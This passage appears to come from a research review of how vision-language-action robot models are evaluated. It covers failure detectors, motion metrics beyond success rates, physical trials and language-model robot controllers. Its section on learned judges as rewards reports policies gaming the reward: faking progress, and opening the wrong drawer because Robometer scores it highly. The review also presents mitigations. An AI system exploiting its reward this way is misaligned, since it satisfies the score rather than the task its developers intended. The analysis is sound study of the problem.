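In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues try to limit both false alarms and missed failures with a detector called VLA-TuG, which must raise the alarm before the failure happens. A user sets the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and the lowest acceptable share of failures caught in time. A statistical procedure then uses recorded successes and failures to look for alarm thresholds that meet both targets with high probability. When test conditions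 matched those of the recordings, VLA-TuG met both targets in every run for which the procedure certified a threshold, compared with 57–71% of runs for earlier detectors.

That guarantee weakened on new tasks, where the limit on false alarms held in only 40–86% of the certified runs, though that was still better than the earlier detectors, which reached at most 21%. A statistical guarantee covers scenes like those used for calibration, and moving an object can create a scene unlike them.

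### Does the error rate rise when objects move?

Nobody appears to have measured $f$ for one judge on the same tasks with and without a moved object. Tests of other changes suggest that detectors become less reliable when the scene differs from their training data. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a detector fitted to runs in which something blocked part of the camera's view. Its AUROC was 97% when the view was partly blocked and 69% when the camera shook.

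In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE's method under a wider range of changes. They calibrated it on familiar scenes, then tested it on altered LIBERO scenes in simulation and on a physical arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different starting poses. Their own method also trains and calibrates the detector on runs with clutter and reworded instructions. The table gives F1 averaged over nine threshold settings. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

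| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

On the physical arm running π0, both detectors had a lower F1 score than a rule that labels every run a failure. That rule scores well on F1 when failures are common and would be useless in practice, but the result still shows how little a detector calibrated on familiar scenes can add. Training on altered scenes helped in all four columns. The alterations were not mainly moved targets, so the gain on moved objects is uncertain.

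How reliably a judge detects a failure depends heavily on the kind of failure the moved object causes. LIBERO-PRO's swaps often lead the arm to the wrong object, and *Guardian* reports that its judge recognised 85% of wrong-object failures. A shift of a few centimetres is more likely to cause a poor grasp or an object set down slightly off target. Guardian's judge recognised 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes but only 61% of cases in which the right object ended in the wrong state or place, which gives an $f$ of 39% for the latter. Navasardyan and colleagues, using examples rather than counts, found that judges usually catch wrong objects but tend to miss wrong placements, slipped grasps and grippers that close on nothing. Small shifts may therefore raise $f$ more than swaps do.

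A policy's internal activity can contain better information about a moved object's position than its actions suggest. *ProbeAct* (2026) examined 300 runs of OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Plus scenes with altered layouts. In failed runs, the gripper first closed an average of 35 cm from the target, while a small network estimated the target's position from the model's internal activity to within about 10 to 12 cm. A robot could detect a miss this large by comparing the two positions. But an estimate that is off by 10 cm can't reveal a 3 cm error in aim, which is enough to miss a small carton.

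### When the verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If a learned judge supplies the score, training can also reinforce behaviour that the judge wrongly scores highly.

In the simplest cases, the policy never learns the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy only on a vision-language model's scores for assembling a nut in simulation. The policy's reward rose during training, but it never succeeded. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that this was the main way general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as sources of reward. Policies learned behaviour that looked like progress, such as bringing an object close to its goal without finishing.

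Developers can catch these cases by measuring true success. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler case in *CriticHack*, where true success and wrong behaviour rose together. They trained a diffusion policy, a smaller network built for one task, to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera frames against the instruction. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot opened the upper drawer further and failed to open the middle one. For comparison, they trained other copies of the policy on the simulator's measure of task completion.

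| Reward used in training | Success, simulated (%) | Wrong drawer, simulated (%) | Success, physical (%) | Wrong drawer, physical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| True task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

The physical figures come from 120 trials per row on a Franka arm, with no further training. In these trials, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on true completion. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

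Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Most failures in that comparison were attempts that made almost no progress, which are easy to recognise. When the failures were all wrong-drawer runs, it scored the success higher 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes rise. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for departing from the original policy $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each possible run $\tau$, which earns reward $r(\tau)$, the probability

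$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more frequent when its average reward is above the average for all the runs it can replace. In the drawer task, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 for all runs together, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every run received the average score for its type, $\beta = 0.5$ would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%. The actual changes were close to these. Training replaced failures that made no progress with both successes and wrong-drawer runs, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher.

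A single overall value of $f$ can be misleading when a judge's verdicts guide training. Robometer recommends ending an attempt once the model's predicted success probability passes 0.6. In a related drawer test, that rule accepted only 73% of real successes but 89% of wrong-drawer runs, so $f$ was 89% for this kind of failure. Training made that kind more common, so a judge's average $f$ can rise during training even if the judge doesn't change.

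A stricter threshold helps with some errors. *VLAW* (2026) used a vision-language model to choose which runs a policy should learn from, and found that plain yes-or-no answers let through too many failures. It then accepted a run only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80%, which substantially reduced false successes in a check of 40 hand-labelled runs. The stricter filter may also discard more good runs, and it can't fix Robometer's drawer problem, where the wrong runs score as high as the right ones.

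### Can training on verdicts make a policy more robust?

Luo and colleagues removed most of the harm while still using Robometer to score attempts. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting place, rendered the images again and scored those instead. The upper drawer then appears in its original position, partly open, so pulling it further earns little. Wrong-drawer runs averaged 0.19 under this reward, below the average of 0.27 for all runs. Policies trained this way did about as well as those trained on true completion (last row of the drawer table). The method needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also worked on the physical arm.

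The researchers also propose labeling one batch of the original policy's runs by outcome before training, then comparing the average reward for each outcome. This test correctly predicted whether wrong-object runs would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance.

In their second task, the robot had to stack a bright red target cube on a block while a similar decoy cube stood beside the target. The original policy chose a cube mostly by its position, and Robometer happened to score stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the decoy stood in that position, but eliminated them and raised success to 88% when the target stood there.

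Luo and colleagues trained and tested each policy with the target in one position, so a policy that always took the cube from that position would also have scored well. The 88% therefore may not mean that the policy had learned to recognise the red cube. Even a success signal that is always correct would reward taking the cube from a fixed position if the layout never changed, so training would also have to vary the positions.

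Some evidence suggests that practice with accurate verdicts can carry over to new situations. Zetta, a system by Ding and colleagues that adds monitors and recovery skills to a robot model, practised a simulated pick-and-place task at a stove. The skills it kept raised success on similar tasks without further practice, from 58% to 82% at a sink, 62% to 80% at a cabinet and 72% to 90% at a toaster. The robot model's weights never changed, so these gains came from better recovery, not from the model learning to find objects in new places.

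## What does a pass mark leave out about how the task was done?

In one simulated LIBERO-Spatial run, π0.5 picks up a bowl from a ramekin, drops it, picks it up again and puts it on the plate. The run counts as a success, just like one in which the bowl goes straight to the plate. This verdict is correct, but it leaves out the drop.

Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) use this run in *Is Success All You Need?* to illustrate what a success rate can hide. They compared the motion in successful runs with and without LIBERO-Plus's seven kinds of change, such as a shifted camera. They tested π0.5 and VLANeXt, a 2026 VLA, on all four suites, but ran OpenVLA-OFT only on LIBERO-Spatial because they expected it to fail too often elsewhere.

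They measured four aspects of each successful run:

- Duration is the simulated time from start to finish, so a slow computer makes no difference.
- Path length is how far the robot's hand travels, or how far its joints turn.
- Gripper movement is the total distance that the fingers open and close. A drop and a second grasp roughly double it.
- Jerk is how quickly the acceleration changes. A car that brakes gently has low jerk, and one whose driver stamps on the brake has high jerk.

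### Similar success rates, different motion

The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded after a change, and how much the motion in those successful runs differed from the same model's undisturbed runs. Each difference is the median over a suite's ten tasks.

| Suite | Change | Model | Success (%) | Duration (%) | Hand jerk (%) | Gripper movement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Camera | π0.5 | 69.7 | +22.5 | +24.1 | +37.8 |
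| Spatial | Camera | VLANeXt | 68.0 | +4.2 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| Object | Camera | π0.5 | 84.1 | +5.0 | +19.9 | −1.6 |
| Object | Camera | VLANeXt | 74.0 | +10.4 | +5.2 | +43.0 |
| Goal | Camera | π0.5 | 73.4 | +12.8 | +9.4 | +38.4 |
| Goal | Object layout | π0.5 | 72.2 | +5.2 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

With a shifted camera in LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 and VLANeXt succeed about equally often, but gripper movement rises by 37.8% for π0.5 and only 2.5% for VLANeXt. The typical spread in gripper movement across π0.5's successful runs also more than quadruples. The run with the dropped bowl comes from this shifted-camera condition.

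Shifting the camera in LIBERO-Object, however, increases VLANeXt's gripper movement by 43.0% but hardly changes π0.5's. The figures don't show which model moves more smoothly overall, because each is relative to that model's own undisturbed runs.

Larger drops in success tend to come with rougher motion. Across 63 combinations of model, suite and change, the rank correlation between the drop in success and the rise in gripper movement is 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation is 0.52 for duration and 0.43 for average hand jerk, but close to zero for the length of the hand's path. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about a third of the variation in rank, so a success rate is a rough guide to how the robot moved.

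### Why the study says little about moved objects

π0.5 has nearly the same success rate in the last two rows of the table, but the camera shift makes its successful runs much rougher, while the layout change barely affects them. The pattern is similar elsewhere. The layout change does not significantly raise any measure in more than five of the ten tasks for any model or suite.

The effects may be small because a moved object makes π0.5 fail outright instead of fumbling and recovering. They may also be small because LIBERO-Plus's layout change mixes moved targets with easier scenes that only add objects, so the successful runs may come mostly from scenes in which the target never moved. Higham and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of scene, so the small effects are not evidence that π0.5 moves normally when its target has shifted.

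### How leaving out failures makes runs look cleaner

The same problem can arise within a single scene. For example, a robot might attempt a task 100 times before a change and 100 times after it, and sometimes drop the object.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a drop | 60 runs, 8 seconds each | 50 runs, 9 seconds each |
| Success after a drop | 40 runs, 14 seconds each | 5 runs, 15 seconds each |
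| Failure after a drop | 0 runs | 45 runs |
| Average duration of successful runs | 10.4 seconds | 9.5 seconds |

After the change, the robot drops the object in 50 runs instead of 40, and successful runs take a second longer both with and without a drop. Yet the average time over all successful runs falls by almost a second, because most runs with a drop now fail and no longer count towards the average.

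Comparing each successful run with an undisturbed run from the same starting state can reduce this distortion. If the 50 clean successes were also clean before the change, and the other 5 also included a drop, then all 55 runs had an earlier average of 8.5 seconds. The comparison then correctly shows that they became a second slower on average.

Failed runs tend to be rougher than successful ones. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports higher jerk in failed LIBERO runs than in successful ones for every version of the model tested. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 58% of failures in simulated runs on LIBERO and a set of kitchen tasks broke a safety rule, such as a limit on contact force, compared with 22% of successes. The camera shift therefore probably affects π0.5 more than the 37.8% rise in gripper movement suggests.

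Higham and colleagues propose this selection effect as one explanation for a surprising result. When the lighting changed in LIBERO-Goal, gripper movement varied less among successful runs than under the original lighting, by 28% for π0.5 and 21% for VLANeXt. Recoveries from bad grasps may have started to fail, leaving mostly clean runs. But success fell by only about six points for each model, so the missing runs probably explain only part of the difference. The researchers also suggest that the change itself may narrow the range of motions a model produces.

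*PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. It uses a learned model to estimate a robot's progress from video. Its efficiency score is high when progress rises steadily and low when the robot loses ground and has to regain it. In a simulated task in which one arm hands a microphone to the other, the single-task model Diffusion Policy had the most efficient successful runs, scoring 94.9, compared with 88.4 for π0 and 84.5 for RDT, another robot model. But it completed only 44% of its 50 runs, while π0 completed 98% and RDT all of them. Diffusion Policy does well when nothing goes wrong but seldom recovers when something does, so it would look like the best of the three if judged only by its successful runs.

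### Why smooth can also mean slow

Including the failed runs creates a different problem, because a stalled arm has very little jerk. Results in *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight simulated two-armed tasks, illustrate this. Higham and colleagues took most of their measures from RoboEval, which also counts collisions and slipped grasps, compares the two arms' heights and speeds, and records how many stages of a task the robot completes.

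When packing a box, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of runs and ACT, a small single-task model, in 48%, a difference too small to show that either is better. But π0.5's hand moved with four times as much jerk as ACT's and travelled 4.6 metres on average, compared with 1.7 for ACT. Across all eight tasks, the model with the highest success rate came first in 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures. A model picked at random from the six would come first in about 17, so success is only loosely related to the other measures.

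ACT had lower hand jerk than the human demonstrations in all eight tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the models' smoothness to how they generate actions, and note that people make small corrections when they operate a robot remotely. Moving more slowly also reduces jerk, and an arm that takes twice as long to follow the same path has one eighth as much. In the block-stacking task, which ACT completed in only 18% of its runs, its hand travelled 0.58 metres in an average of 877 control steps, or less than a millimetre per step. People needed 84 steps to travel 0.42 metres, or 5 millimetres per step.

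In tests on a physical robot, *StairVLA* (2026) adjusts jerk for the duration and size of the motion, includes failed runs, and separately reports the share of time the hand is almost still.

The same caution applies when developers use smoothness to select training recordings. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026) warns that smoothness scores can depend on how long a recording lasts, and notes that the developers of two published scores never tested them on collections that included failures.

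### Does pass-or-fail scoring inflate results by 70%?

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test framework called MetaFine and claims that binary success rates inflate reported abilities by up to 70%. The most direct check scores the same simulated runs by two rules. The loose rule accepts any stable grasp or successful movement of the object. The strict rule also requires the robot to touch the part named in the instruction or to move in the right direction. Each cell gives the loose and then the strict success rate, in per cent. DP3 is a version of Diffusion Policy that uses 3D data.

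| Task | ACT | DP3 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a named part | 87, 49 | 95, 75 | 92, 80 | 73, 37 |
| Press a named part | 79, 63 | 82, 63 | 84, 68 | 76, 59 |
| Slide along a surface | 32, 8 | 27, 5 | 49, 22 | 43, 18 |
| Rotate about an axis | 14, 0 | 11, 0 | 40, 10 | 37, 12 |

The gaps between the loose and strict scores range from 11 to 38 points, but some exceed 70% of the loose score. For instance, when π0.5 rotates an object, three quarters of the runs that pass the loose rule fail the strict one.

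The 70% claim also draws on tests with altered lighting and camera angles. Under the strongest lighting change, for example, π0.5's success at toggling a switch fell from 79% to 11%. But that drop appears in an ordinary success rate as soon as someone changes the lighting, so it isn't evidence that pass-or-fail scoring hides anything. The strict rule is also pass-or-fail. The comparison is good evidence that many success rules are too lenient, but not that every test needs a graded score.

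As an example of fluid motion in the wrong place, Xu and colleagues also cite a model that scored 0.90 out of 1 for smoothness on the rotation task but succeeded only 10% of the time. However, they give no smoothness score for models that never succeeded, which suggests that the score covers only successful runs. If so, the 0.90 describes only the 10% of runs that succeeded, and the rest may have been rough.

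### When a rough success matters

Dropping an empty plastic bowl usually does no harm, but dropping a bowl of soup spills it. Extra gripper movement is harmless in itself, but it may be a sign that the robot dropped something. Taking 22.5% longer hardly matters when a robot clears one table, but on a packing line that normally takes ten seconds per item, it would cut output from 360 items an hour to 294. High jerk wears out the arm, and *SmoothVLA* (2026) notes that it can also demand more torque than the motors can supply, make the arm oscillate and add noise to its sensor readings. These effects matter most in fast or precise work.

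Measuring possible harm directly is often more useful. Fan and colleagues count a simulated run as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, a bystander object moves more than 5 millimetres, or a carried object tilts more than 15 degrees when the task doesn't require it. They record smoothness but don't treat rough motion as a safety fault. All fifteen models with success rates above 90% on LIBERO broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of their runs. π0.5 completed the task but broke at least one rule in 21.4% of its runs, OpenVLA-OFT in 18.1% and VLANeXt in 17.1%.

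These rates depend on the chosen limits and on simulated contact forces, which can be inaccurate. In one LIBERO-Goal task, even the model with the lowest violation rate broke a rule in 89.5% of its successes, so the task itself may make contact hard to avoid. In a small trial with a physical arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. *SafeStage* (2026), which also covers hazards before the motion and in the final state, reports that 71% of successful simulated runs broke a safety requirement.

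A rough success can also be a good sign. A robot that drops a bowl and picks it up again has noticed and corrected a problem, which a robot following a brittle plan fails to do. Penalising every extra movement would favour a model that rarely recovers, like Diffusion Policy in the microphone task, over one that sometimes fumbles but nearly always finishes. For a robot that handles unbreakable objects away from people, the recovery matters more than the lost time.

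Rough execution matters more when successful runs become training data, because a plain success label gives the same credit to a clean run and one with a collision. In *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a learned reward model selected recorded runs from a physical arm. Of the selected runs, 75% completed the task, but only 58% did so without a collision, unnecessary contact or an avoidable recovery.

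Safety labels can provide the missing information. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones from the same starting states in LIBERO-Spatial. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

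## Do the same weaknesses appear on physical robots and in the newest models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators, and most of it concerns models trained on demonstrations. Physical robots have additional problems, such as depth cameras that misread shiny surfaces. The newest general-purpose language models can control a robot without training on demonstrations, so they may not have learned a "usual spot" to reach for. Either difference could change what happens when an object moves.

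### Objects moved by hand

Grant and colleagues ran their planner, SPARK, on a UR10e, an industrial arm with a two-finger gripper. After the language model wrote its plan, an operator moved the object to be picked up, its destination or both by up to about 70 cm. SPARK located each object again before the step that used it. The operator also judged whether the trial succeeded.

| Task | Successes, nothing moved | Successes, objects moved | Median move (cm) | Median time, nothing moved (s) | Median time, objects moved (s) |
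|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utensils in tray | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 20 | 47.8 | 54.4 |
| Stack blocks | 19 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 33 | 30.1 | 37.4 |
| Plushie in bowl | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 21 | 31.1 | 43.5 |
| Utensils in bowl | 18 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 18 | 38.8 | 55.7 |

The robot succeeded in 38 of 40 trials with moved objects (95%) and in 77 of 80 trials without moved objects (96%). No gripper can compensate for a move of 18 cm, so the arm must have been using the new positions. In 36 of the 40 trials with moved objects, the robot needed only its original plan. The other four used five extra plans in total, all in the two bowl tasks.

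Both failures involved a metal spoon. SPARK measured the spoon's position again after the move, but the depth camera placed it 7 to 9 cm too high, and the gripper closed above it.

SPARK did better in the physical tests than in simulation, where its own plans reached 71% after a 10 cm slide, even though the physical objects were moved farther. The physical tasks may be easier, since they don't include the look-alike groceries that confused the vision software. Timing may also matter, because some of the simulated moves came just before the gripper closed. If the operator moves a spoon before SPARK next looks for it, the robot starts its reach with the right position.

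The trials didn't include a VLA. They also don't show how SPARK would handle a shift of 2 to 5 cm, where a gripper can sometimes absorb the move and a new measurement can make the aim worse. Grant and colleagues didn't repeat the trials without the new look, so we don't know how many successes depended on it. With only 40 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be between 83% and 99%.

### Physical evidence on learned models

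The closest physical evidence for learned models is the experiment by Chen, Hou and colleagues described earlier, in which an arm trained in a single layout nearly always failed at new positions. So dependence on familiar positions also occurs outside simulation. However, the objects in that experiment were already in their new places when the arm started.

No published physical trial appears to vary how many centimetres an object moves while a VLA is reaching for it. One likely reason is the time this would take. The startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials of two general-purpose models on six robots, according to the website Understanding Robots. The three-task version of LIBERO-Displace has 180 runs per model, and on hardware someone would have to reset the scene before each run and then shift an object by an exact distance at the right moment.

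Researchers can run fewer physical trials by using them to check a simulator. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 28 simulated tasks with one or two arms. It tested π0.5 and ACT, a smaller model trained only on the benchmark's tasks. Changing an object's starting pose did more harm than changing its size. The pose change lowered ACT's success rate by an average of 21.8% on one-arm tasks and 40.9% on two-arm tasks, relative to its undisturbed rate. The relative losses for π0.5 were 12.9% and 51.4%, but its success rates averaged only 21.2% and 12.6% before any change.

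The physical check used ACT alone, on five one-arm tasks under seven conditions, with 20 trials for each combination. Simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the physical ones ($R^2 = 0.49$). The best-fitting line was

$$SR_{\text{sim}} = 0.86\,SR_{\text{real}} + 15.1$$

with both rates in per cent. A task that succeeds half the time on the physical arm would thus score about 58% in simulation. The relative effects of the changes matched better. When Morgan and colleagues divided each success rate by the undisturbed rate, simulation and hardware differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

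One of the seven conditions was undisturbed. In the others, the researchers changed the object's size or colour, the background, the lighting or the table's colour, or removed the instruction. The results support using the simulator to estimate the effect of such changes, but they don't confirm on hardware that pose is the main difficulty, because none of the conditions changed an object's pose.

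### How reliable are physical robots when nobody moves anything?

Many failures on physical robots have causes other than a moved object. SPARK succeeded in 165 of 220 physical trials across eleven combinations of task and robot, with no objects deliberately moved. It washed a plate in all 20 attempts but folded a T-shirt with two arms in only 6. A single arm never folded a black or grey shirt, because the vision software couldn't consistently find the hem on dark fabric.

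*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) measures the reliability and speed of VLAs together. A Franka arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another, controlled either by a VLA or, for comparison, by a person operating it remotely. The basic measurement is $F(t)$, the share of operations finished within $t$ seconds. An operation counts as never finishing if the robot loses an item outside the workspace, leaves one on the table at the end or triggers a safety stop. $F(t)$ therefore levels off below 100%, and the gap is the rate of these failures.

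PhAIL's main score is the human's average time divided by the model's, with every operation capped at 240 seconds:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\int_0^{240}\big(1-F_{\text{human}}(t)\big)\,dt}{\int_0^{240}\big(1-F_{\text{model}}(t)\big)\,dt}$$

Suppose a person always takes 10 seconds. A robot that takes 40 seconds in 80% of operations and fails in the rest, with each failure counted as 240 seconds, averages 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 240 = 80 seconds and scores 10/80 = 12.5%. A robot that always takes 70 seconds scores 10/70 = 14.3%. The second robot ranks higher, although the first is faster in 80% of operations.

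The ranking in the real data also depends on the measure. ACT came third of four models on the main score but first on the chance of beating the human's time in a randomly chosen pair of operations. π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 were too close to separate. The best model took about seven times as long as the human on average, with failures counted as the full 240 seconds.

PhAIL shows that these models are slow and sometimes fail at ordinary picking. The items' starting positions vary from run to run, but Arkhangelskiy didn't recreate the same arrangements for each model or measure how far items had shifted, so we can't tell how much of the slowness and failure is due to where the items lie.

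### General-purpose models as robot controllers

Nvidia researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, without training it on robot data. In the agentic version, the model worked in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. unwire.hk reported the results in *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026).

| Controller | Success (%) | Computing time or cost |
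|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, agentic | 74.8 | $36.40 per successful task |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | 66.3 | $1.96 per successful task, 18.56 seconds per decision |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8 | Milliseconds per decision |
| π0.5 | 28.0 | Milliseconds per decision |

The top two entries on Nvidia's public RoboLab leaderboard are also systems built around language models, scoring 86.0% and 57.1%. The best specialised robot model scores 51.0%. The top system's listed inputs appear to include depth images, which the specialised models don't use, so its lead may not come from the language model alone.

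In tests from July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves. But they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple orientation tools.

The scores don't show whether these models depend on familiar positions as the VLAs do, but LIBERO-PRO gives a better indication. OpenRUA, the language-model agent mentioned earlier, had not practised on the tasks but scored far higher there than π0.5. ORA, a similar agent built on an open-weight model, scored 81.4% on eight settings, according to Grant and colleagues. Agents of this kind evidently cope much better than VLAs when objects have moved before the task starts.

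These agents are poorly suited to objects that move during the task. ORA typically took 14 to 25 minutes per run, and the simulator paused while each agent was thinking. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision, so an object moving at 3 cm/s, the slowest speed in LIBERO-Dynamic, would travel about 56 cm before the model's next command. A single nudge should do less harm, because the object will be at rest when the model next looks. But if the object is nudged while the model is choosing a grasp, the gripper will still close in the old place. One researcher quoted in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* also considers the model too slow and not reactive enough to sudden changes.

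Better control software can reduce the time per task. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the evaluator Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with physical arms. With new tools that let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, successes rose from 5 of 10 to 10 of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Sending several commands at once has the same drawback as a long action chunk if a bottle moves partway through, but Robocurve's test didn't include moved bottles.

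### A humanoid in unfamiliar rooms

In November 2026, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim, which tests nine language models on ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model writes code to direct the robot, while a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. The model gets five practice runs per task and can save instructions for later. The scored runs use unfamiliar room layouts and lighting. This is a harder test of changed layouts than LIBERO-PRO was for several systems described earlier, which practised and were scored in the same arrangement.

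Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 71.0, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lowest at 29.1. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, so part of its score came from unfinished tasks.

All nine models earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, which adds 10 points to every score. GPT-6.2 Astra also excelled at the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. If it succeeded in all ten attempts at each of these four tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six.

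Grasping was a persistent problem. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials the models placed only five dishes in the rack. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms. Laurente-Ticong doesn't report how often the hand missed because it was in the wrong position and how often the fingers failed to hold on. The test also has no matching runs in a familiar room, so the scores don't show how much the new layouts lowered performance.

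### Single tasks and whole workflows

Robots' Last Exam, first published on 28 November 2026, tests nine models on 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. A workflow might be making a drink, which requires fetching the right items and operating equipment in order. Depending on the mode, the model controls either free-floating grippers and a movable camera or a simulated Astribot S1, a two-armed robot with the limits of a real body. A separate test breaks the work into 80 single tasks, each with a prepared starting state.

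| Test | Best result |
|---|---|
| Single tasks | 46 of 80, by Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Workflows with free-floating grippers | 5 of 16, by Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Workflows with the Astribot S1 | 0 of 16, by all nine models |

Before a single task, the evaluator puts every object where it should be. In a workflow, each step starts with the objects wherever the model left them, so a cup set down in the wrong place can spoil the next step. The fall from 57.5% on single tasks to 31% on workflows might reflect this carried-over error.

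But longer jobs are harder even if every step starts from a perfect state. If a workflow has $k$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $q$, the whole workflow succeeds with probability $q^k$. If the 80 single tasks are the steps of the 16 workflows, each workflow has five steps on average. With $q = 0.575$, all five steps would succeed 6.3% of the time, or in about one workflow out of 16.

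Claude Fable 5.2 finished five workflows with the floating grippers. It may have corrected some of its mistakes along the way, or the easy steps may have been concentrated in a few workflows. Either way, the lower workflow score isn't evidence that errors carried over from one step to the next, though they may well have. To measure this, researchers would have to start the same step from a prepared state and from the state the model had left, then compare the results.

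The zeros with the Astribot S1 are also hard to interpret. If each workflow had a 6.3% chance of success, a model would fail all 16 about 35% of the time. However, Claude Fable 5.2's drop from five to zero on the same workflows suggests that the robot's body makes them harder, because the arms have limited reach and the camera no longer moves freely. These results don't show whether a model would notice a cup that someone else had moved.

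### When the mix of tasks decides the ranking

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 physical ones on three kinds of robot. The simulated tasks fall into five groups: generalisation, memory, precision, long tasks and open-ended instructions. The generalisation group varies the background, lighting, clutter and target objects, with up to 25 unrelated objects on the table. The physical tests use a standard procedure for resetting the scene so that, unlike in PhAIL, different models can face the same layout. But *RoboDojo* doesn't report how success changes when only the target's position changes.

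GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo's simulated ranking. Understanding Robots examined the individual results and found that the model did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models showed the opposite pattern. A couple more tasks requiring precise movements might have put another model first.

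In a made-up example, model A succeeds in 90% of knowledge tasks and 20% of precision tasks, while model B succeeds in 40% of knowledge tasks and 60% of precision tasks.

| Knowledge tasks | Precision tasks | Model A's average (%) | Model B's average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| 18 | 24 | 50.0 | 51.4 |

Replacing one of the 42 tasks reverses the two models' ranking. Someone choosing a robot to load tube racks should look at the precision score and ignore the average.

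RoboDojo's maintainers have since put agents such as GPT-6 Astra in a separate ranking from VLAs and world models. This avoids comparing very different kinds of system, but the order within each ranking still depends on the mix of tasks. A model that loses track of a target after a 5 cm shift could lead either ranking if few tasks require it to detect such shifts.

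## How should a test be designed to expose brittle plans?

A test for brittle plans has to shift objects and compare the results with runs without a shift. LIBERO-Displace varies the size of the shift, and LIBERO-MAX compares runs that share the same opening actions, but neither appears to give the robot false reports of success. The design below does all three in one simulated task, putting a carton in a basket, and then in 19 similar tasks.

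### Which moves to test

The evaluator first fixes the instruction and the success predicate. Wording alone can change a score a lot. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested robot models on 120 simulated tasks, and π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3% when the instructions were vaguer. The predicate should also cover objects that the robot is supposed to leave alone. Nvidia, which developed RoboLab, describes a run in which the robot put all the plastic bottles in a bin, as instructed, then added an orange and still passed.

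The test should shift objects by distances both smaller and larger than the gripper can tolerate. Success in LIBERO-Displace collapsed somewhere between 2 and 5 cm, so this test uses 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 cm. A wider object would need a different set of distances.

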